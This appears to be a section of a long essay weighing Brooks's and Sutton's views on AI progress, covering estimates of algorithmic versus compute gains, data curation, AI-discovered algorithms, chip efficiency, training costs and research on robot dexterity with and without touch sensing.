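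In the Sequoia interview, the founders sounded a lot like Brooks. The interviewer asked whether AI companies could get past the limits of the internet by using synthetic data, meaning training examples that programs generate. Sutton called this "a big mistake". Javed asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big AI companies went on vacation. When the interviewer brought up self-driving cars trained in simulators, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators and fix them each time they failed to match the road. Unlike Brooks, Javed thinks the engineers could eventually become unnecessary, because an agent could build a simulator from its own experience and correct it whenever its predictions failed.

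Getting to that point will take a lot of design work. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a 2025 NeurIPS talk by Sutton, describes a system in which every part learns continually and each weight has its own learned step size, which controls how much a new example can change that weight. The system also continually forms its own abstractions through a five-step progression. People worked out this design over many years, though it consists of general methods of the kind Sutton accepts. He describes what he has so far as "a vision and inklings", so Oak isn't yet evidence for either man's position.

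### How much came from better algorithms?

Researchers have tried to measure how much ingenuity and computation have each contributed to language models. They usually estimate how much computation an improvement saves. If a new method matches the old one's performance with a tenth of the computation, the improvement counts as a factor of ten.

Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this idea to hundreds of models. They estimated that better methods had cut the computation needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, the computation that developers used grew about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better methods devised by people would account for nearly two fifths of the combined growth.

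The estimate is shaky, however, because it assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make the estimated progress up to nine times slower, and Anson Ho himself, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Other estimates share some of the weaknesses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the yearly saving at four- to eightfold for Meta's LLaMA models, but had too little data to check whether the saving depended on a model's scale.

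In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments instead of relying on historical records. They removed or replaced one improvement at a time in a small modern transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed. For most improvements, the increase was less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted a 21.7-fold total gain over the older design, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

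The team then compared transformers with the older design, the LSTM, which reads text in order and keeps a memory of what it has read. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. The team calculated an advantage of about 77-fold for the amount of computation developers used in 2017.

This happens when the two designs have different scaling exponents, like the molecular networks discussed earlier. If the LSTM's reducible error falls as C^(−a), where C is computation, and the transformer's falls as C^(−b), with b larger than a, the saving grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). If a were three quarters of b, every 10,000-fold increase in computation would make the saving ten times larger, even if nobody improved the transformer.

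Extending the trend to the computation of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues arrived at a total saving of about 3,360-fold:

| Change | Saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho notes that such figures require extrapolating the results across about five orders of magnitude of computation. A more carefully tuned LSTM might also have scaled better.

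If the result is even roughly right, though, the original question is partly meaningless. The 352-fold saving required both the invention of the transformer and the computation that made it useful, so there is no correct way to divide the saving between them. The choice of baseline matters just as much. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models improves by 63% a year compared with an LSTM and not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

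The transformer is therefore the kind of algorithm Sutton wants, one that scales with computation. The result also fits Brooks's point that the computation would have achieved far less without somebody's good idea. The hundreds of smaller refinements account for little of the total, although some of them made training stable enough to run at large scale.

### The work that goes into data

Much of the progress that did not come from architecture came from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) collected one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models using combinations of design and text, then tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. The newer text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for the newer designs.

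This result strongly supports Brooks, but the kind of work people do on data has changed. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, so it depended directly on human taste. By 2025, researchers were training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. Someone still has to design the classifier, but the classifier selects the pages, and this is how Sutton thinks knowledge should enter a system. Patel and Han also warn that clean data may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text along with the good. Their experiments used only about a thousandth of the computation that Gundlach and colleagues assume for 2023.

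Their experiment also left out the data that companies pay people to make. Surge AI, which hires people to write and grade training examples, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, Epoch AI reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions on data. Some of that money goes to reinforcement learning environments, practice tasks with automatic scoring. An AI system learns from its own attempts at such a task, much as Sutton recommends, but somebody had to invent the task and decide what counts as success. Brooks's point about choosing the ends applies more clearly to these environments than to tokens or sound frames.

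Some human work continues after training. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's driverless taxis blocked junctions whose traffic lights had failed. Waymo explained that its cars can handle dark signals but sometimes send a request for confirmation, and that more than 7,000 dark signals had produced a backlog of requests. Brooks infers that Waymo had too few people on duty to answer them. He adds that Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Few of these tasks need much ingenuity, but the total cost of the service should include them.

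### When AI does the designing

Brooks's argument in 2019 assumed that any ingenuity in a system had to come from people. That has become less true. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a computer search for a learning rule, the formula an agent uses to change its behaviour after each experience. Researchers normally write such rules by hand, but here a separate neural network produced the rule. The team trained that network on the experience of many agents, favouring changes that helped the agents earn more reward. The resulting rule beat all existing rules on a standard set of 57 Atari video games. It also beat several leading hand-written rules on tests not used in the search.

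This is a good example of what Sutton calls a meta-method. People still chose the games, made reward the goal and designed the network that produced the rule, but they did not work out the rule itself, which had taken the most insight in earlier systems.

In November 2026 AI contributed even more to a result in computer science. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, solves a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest total length of cable that joins a group of towns. The new algorithm finds it in time proportional to the size of the network, without making random choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three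 as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the researchers verified, simplified and clarified its output.

The result is awkward for Sutton too. In June 2026 he had argued that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own output, and so cannot make real discoveries. Yet a kind of system he expects to be superseded produced an idea that specialists had missed for decades, which is a discovery by any ordinary standard. He could reply that people checked this algorithm, and he had already made an exception for mathematics.

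Brooks's argument depends on which human work is counted. GPT-6.2 Astra rests on an enormous amount of it, including the transformer, the training methods and everything that people had written about algorithms. If all of that counts, the total is still huge. But the same work also serves every other problem given to the model, so the share for any one solution is small. For the spanning tree algorithm, people had to choose the problem and check the answer, but they didn't have to devise a new architecture and training regime.

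*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that even if automated research greatly improved algorithms, the largest gains would not come until developers had enough computation to use them. That follows from the kind of scale-dependence that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Data work may be easier to automate. Patel and Han report a suggestion by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data seem like ones an automated researcher could find by training models on different collections and keeping whichever collection worked best.

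In 2025, Patel had asked Sutton whether it might make sense to have AI researchers build specialised, hand-crafted solutions after all, if millions of them become available and their number grows with computation. Sutton was sceptical. He said AlphaZero had improved on its predecessor by dropping human knowledge, and asked why anyone would bring in another agent's expertise when learning from experience works so well. One possible answer is the spanning tree algorithm, a highly specialised design, useful for a single problem, that a general system produced using computation. Sutton warned against hand-crafted knowledge because the people who supply it cannot grow in number as fast as computers do, but that reason does not apply when the designer is a program.

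## Cost, power and robot hands

Even if AI takes over much of the design work, the computers will still cost money. The last three of Brooks's six objections in 2019 were about limits on data, money, chips and electricity. His point about money has largely held up, but he was mostly wrong about chips. Since then he has turned to the sense of touch, which he thinks robots need before they can use their hands as people do.

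### Chips since 2019

Brooks wrote that, according to some computer architects, the doubling time for computation on a single chip was moving from one year to twenty. He gave no source, but the twenty-year figure matches a chart that the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson were showing in lectures at the time. The chart tracks how fast a single processor runs a standard set of ordinary programs. In the 1990s that speed doubled about every year and a half. By 2018 it was rising by about 3.5% a year, enough to double it every twenty years.

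An ordinary program mostly does one thing after another, so it can't make much use of extra transistors. A neural network consists largely of multiplications that a chip can do at the same time, and chips kept improving at that kind of work. NVIDIA's V100 chip, from 2017, can do up to 125 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The H100, a 2022 chip of almost the same size, can do about 990 trillion, which amounts to a doubling about every 20 months.

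Brooks's point about power is stronger. Until around 2006, engineers could shrink transistors and cut their power use in proportion, so a faster chip drew no more electricity than a slower one. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, against 300 for the V100, though it does about 3.4 times as much work per watt.

Brooks also compared the 2,500 watts that a self-driving car's computer needs with the 20 watts that a human brain needs. The first figure matches 2018 press reports on prototype cars but was soon out of date as a general guide. In April 2019 Tesla presented a car computer that drew about 72 watts, although cars with that computer still needed an attentive driver. The brain figure is a standard estimate, based on a resting adult using roughly 100 watts and the brain accounting for about a fifth of that.

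A reader objected under Brooks's post that people take much longer to train than computers. Someone who spends 10,000 hours mastering a skill with a 20-watt brain uses 200 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 2,500-watt computer for 80 hours. Brooks replied that it takes 10,000 hours to become an expert, but that children learn many concepts in seconds.

Brooks's sixth objection was that engineers would have to tie chips to particular networks and design new hardware for every new problem. Mostly they haven't needed to. NVIDIA announced the V100 a month before the paper that introduced the transformer, yet the chip ran transformers well, because transformers rely on the same kind of multiplication as earlier networks. Some companies choose to tie a chip to one network anyway, which may make sense for a popular model. Taalas, a startup in Toronto, builds the weights of a single language model into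 a chip, so a customer who wants a different model needs a different chip.

Brooks now sees specialised chips more favourably. In his January 2026 scorecard, he wrote that the end of Moore's law had "opened up a new golden era of chip design", with unheard-of speedups for machine learning.

### The cost of training

In 2019 Brooks complained that only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks then in use, and this has since become much more true. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and by January 2026 Brooks put the cost of training a new language model in the billions of dollars. Stanford University's AI Index credits companies with nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity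 that year, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI.

The falling price of computation, on which Sutton relies, doesn't prevent total spending from rising. If a unit of computation gets 30% cheaper in a year but developers use four times as many units, they spend 2.8 times as much.

Brooks added that this was "not a sustainable model for getting further in intelligent systems". Costs kept rising for seven years and AI systems kept getting better, so this separate claim has been wrong so far. The growth in spending can't last forever, since at 2.4-fold a year a billion-dollar training run would cost 80 billion dollars in five years. But even if spending stopped growing, developers could still buy more computation every year as chips got cheaper. Brooks would need to show that progress depends on continued growth in spending, which he didn't try to do.

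In May 2025, Brooks explained in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* that robotics has its own cost problem. Language models could learn from existing text, but robot companies have to pay people to perform manual tasks while cameras, gloves or remote-controlled robots record them. Universities can't afford thousands of hours of this.

### Why Brooks thinks robots need touch

In his September 2025 essay, Brooks says that developers are spending all this money on the wrong data. Tesla and Figure, two makers of humanoid robots, planned to train their machines on video of people doing everyday tasks. Other developers use teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control and a network learns to copy the recorded movements. Brooks argues that both kinds of recording contain little or nothing of what a hand feels.

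This extends Brooks's argument about front ends for speech and language. Engineers had worked out how to record and transmit sound and pictures long before anyone trained neural networks on them. They have no such tradition for touch, and no standard way to store what a fingertip feels and play it back to someone else.

The human hand produces a lot of sensory data to record. Its hairless skin has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some keep firing while the pressure lasts, and others fire mainly when it changes. Each kind includes some receptors that cover a small patch of skin and others that cover a large one. One type detects the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons also measure stretch and force.

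Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She can still see the match, feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. But she repeatedly fails to get a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn the match the right way round. She eventually succeeds, but it takes her four times as long.

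The videos show how much a person normally relies on her fingertips, but they are weaker evidence about robots. The woman had just lost a sense she had used all her life, and had no time to practise without it. A robot that has never had touch can learn to make better use of its cameras over thousands of attempts.

Brooks also thinks the robots are learning the wrong thing. Developers usually train a policy, a rule that goes straight from the current sensor readings to the next action. He suggests that people instead follow a plan made up of smaller tasks and use touch to adjust it as they go. He is less sure of a further argument, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether. In January 2026 he said it "may not hold up", but he was still confident that the other two arguments would hold for at least ten years.

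Brooks forecasts that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He says the forecast first appeared in March 2025, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. When he repeated it in January 2026, he added that dexterity might improve markedly and still be pathetic. The forecast is hard to test because he gives no score at which a hand would stop being pathetic. He discloses a commercial interest in the question. His company, Robust AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why he builds them when humanoids are on the way.

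### Robots that work by sight

The strongest evidence against Brooks came from a test his own colleague designed. In September 2025 Benjie Holson, who works with him at Robust AI, published fifteen household challenges, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five categories. A robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken. Holson explained in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that robots that learned from demonstrations could already fold towels, because folding needs only a simple pinch and a precision of one to three centimetres. He chose tasks that he thought would demand more, such as using a key, peeling an orange and spreading peanut butter. Brooks cited the challenges in his essay as examples of what robots couldn't do.

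Three months later the robotics company Physical Intelligence had done most of the challenges. The company took π0.6, a network it had already trained on many robot tasks, and trained it further on each challenge, usually with less than nine hours of new data. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%. The robots completed 72% of the work if partly finished attempts are counted. A general model for images and text that had the same extra training but no earlier robot training never succeeded and completed 9% of the work.

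Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* counts eleven completed challenges. Physical Intelligence counts ten. Its robot also peeled an orange, but it used a metal tool, which broke the rules, and the company doesn't count that attempt. The company also made the key task easier by letting the robot pick up the key from a table. Holson had wanted the robot to sort out a ring of keys dropped into its hand, without putting them down. His *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* lists that version as unclaimed, along with peeling an orange, hanging up a dress shirt and one of the door challenges.

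The robots had no touch or force sensors. Holson told Scientific American that he had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require them, but "apparently you just throw more video demonstrations at it". A wrist camera close to the fingers records how far the rubber fingertips bend or the bread squashes, and the network can estimate the force from that. Visual data alone was enough for these tasks about half the time, although Brooks had written that it "can't possibly be enough to infer how to be dexterous".

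Other developers have improved on that reliability by using much more data, as Sutton would expect. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a model that learned from 270,000 hours of recorded manual work. Its error on a new task followed a power law in the amount of general training data, whereas the molecular networks' error followed one in computation. The model also had to be large enough, since a version with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving while versions with 6 and 7 billion continued. The error measures how well the model predicts the next movement, so a small error doesn't guarantee that the robot finishes the job.

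In April 2026 Generalist reported success rates for its next model, GEN-1, which had been trained on half a million hours of data. Each task in the table needed only about an hour of data from the robot itself.

| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

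GEN-1 had better algorithms as well as more data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Its general training data came from people who wore cheap recording devices as they worked, with no robots involved. Generalist mentions sensors other than cameras in its later model but doesn't say whether they detect touch, so these results challenge Brooks less clearly than the peanut butter example does.

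Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, bears more directly on Brooks's fourth objection, about how few examples people need. It tested a robot on ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet. The robot succeeded 59% of the time after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and 83% of the time with five minutes of data and a brief round of training.

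A network can therefore learn a simple new task from a handful of examples if it has already been trained on enough data. GEN-1's half a million hours of training data equal about 86 years of sixteen-hour days. A four-year-old has been awake for perhaps 20,000 hours, and according to Brooks she can open doors with handles she has never seen before. So people still learn from far less data overall. But a company has to train the network only once and can then copy it to every robot.

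Skills have also begun to transfer between robots. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded T-shirts with an industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time. According to The Decoder, experienced human operators did equally well when controlling that robot for the first time.

An even more general system is catching up. In November 2026 the robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind the spanning tree algorithm, on a two-armed robot. Astra averaged a 41.2% success rate across 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 量子位. Its predecessor had managed 19.6% two months earlier. Astra was also the first model in this test to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a crumpled T-shirt, a task earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts.

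### What touch adds

Robots can do more without touch than Brooks expected, but some of the best evidence that touch would help them also appeared in 2026. In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues from Berkeley, NVIDIA, Stanford and other institutions recorded 100 hours of manipulation data rich in touch and built a model that reacts to touch. They used hands with several jointed fingers instead of simple grippers.

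贾 (2026), in *李飞飞第一篇“触觉”论文*, reports that when the team first fed force readings straight into an existing model, its success rate fell from 17% to 6%. This was partly because the model processed images only 5 to 10 times a second, while a robot needs more than 20 touch readings a second to catch an object as it slips. The team gave touch data its own faster path through the network and encoded it as a pattern over time, because a single pressure reading isn't enough to distinguish sliding from pressing.

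On twelve real tasks, the new model succeeded 65% of the time, against 35% for the best model that used only vision. When the team removed the touch input, success fell to 42%. On the lock task, the new model succeeded in 70% of attempts, while the vision-only model never succeeded. Physical Intelligence's robot had turned a key without touch sensing, but it used a simple gripper with a camera close by. The fingers of a more human-like hand may hide the key from view, which would make touch more valuable for the humanoids Brooks was writing about than for robots with grippers.

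T-Rex supports Brooks because touch helped a great deal and people had to work out how to feed it in. But the model still learned the tasks from data, and 100 hours is a small amount. The missing tradition of recording touch has also begun to develop. According to yukun (2026), in *新一轮触觉热，真正值得关注的不只是硬件*, Tsinghua University, Berkeley and six other institutions trained a model called FTP-1 on about 3,000 hours of touch data from 26 sources. The 21 types of sensor produced incompatible signals, so the researchers divided the hand into 24 regions and translated every signal into a common format for each region. Brooks said touch would need this sort of human-designed front end. He may have been right about what was missing but too pessimistic about how long it would take to supply it.

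### From demonstration to deployment

Brooks's forecast is about dexterity that companies can deploy, and none of these results refutes it. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene the company arranged to avoid difficulties. Generalist partly addresses this concern by showing long unbroken runs, including 1,800 blocks packed in a row. But GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so even with a 99% success rate it would spoil about three boxes an hour, which people would have to deal with.

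Homes are harder than factories because everything in them varies. Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to need ten times as much data. In December 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) still described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks for robots. But Holson has cut his estimate for home robots from at least fifteen years to at least six. He and Brooks could both be right, since a robot could be useful around the house with hands much worse than a person's.

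By November 2026 Brooks was making a broader argument, in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (Brooks, 2026). He grants that neural networks and reinforcement learning are having "tremendous success after success", but says this doesn't mean progress will always depend on them. He compares them to steam power, which transformed mining, factories, ships and railways over two centuries but stopped driving new inventions around 1900. Steam turbines still generate much of the world's electricity, but steam was no use for aeroplanes. Since new technologies take decades to become practical, Brooks wants researchers to start work now on the successors to today's methods.

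Sutton could agree with nearly all of this. At Oak Lab he is already looking for a successor to the current methods, and his lesson was never specifically about neural networks. If another general method that improves with computation replaces them, the bitter lesson will still hold. Brooks doesn't predict what the successor will be, and he writes "We do not know" about how far the current methods can go.
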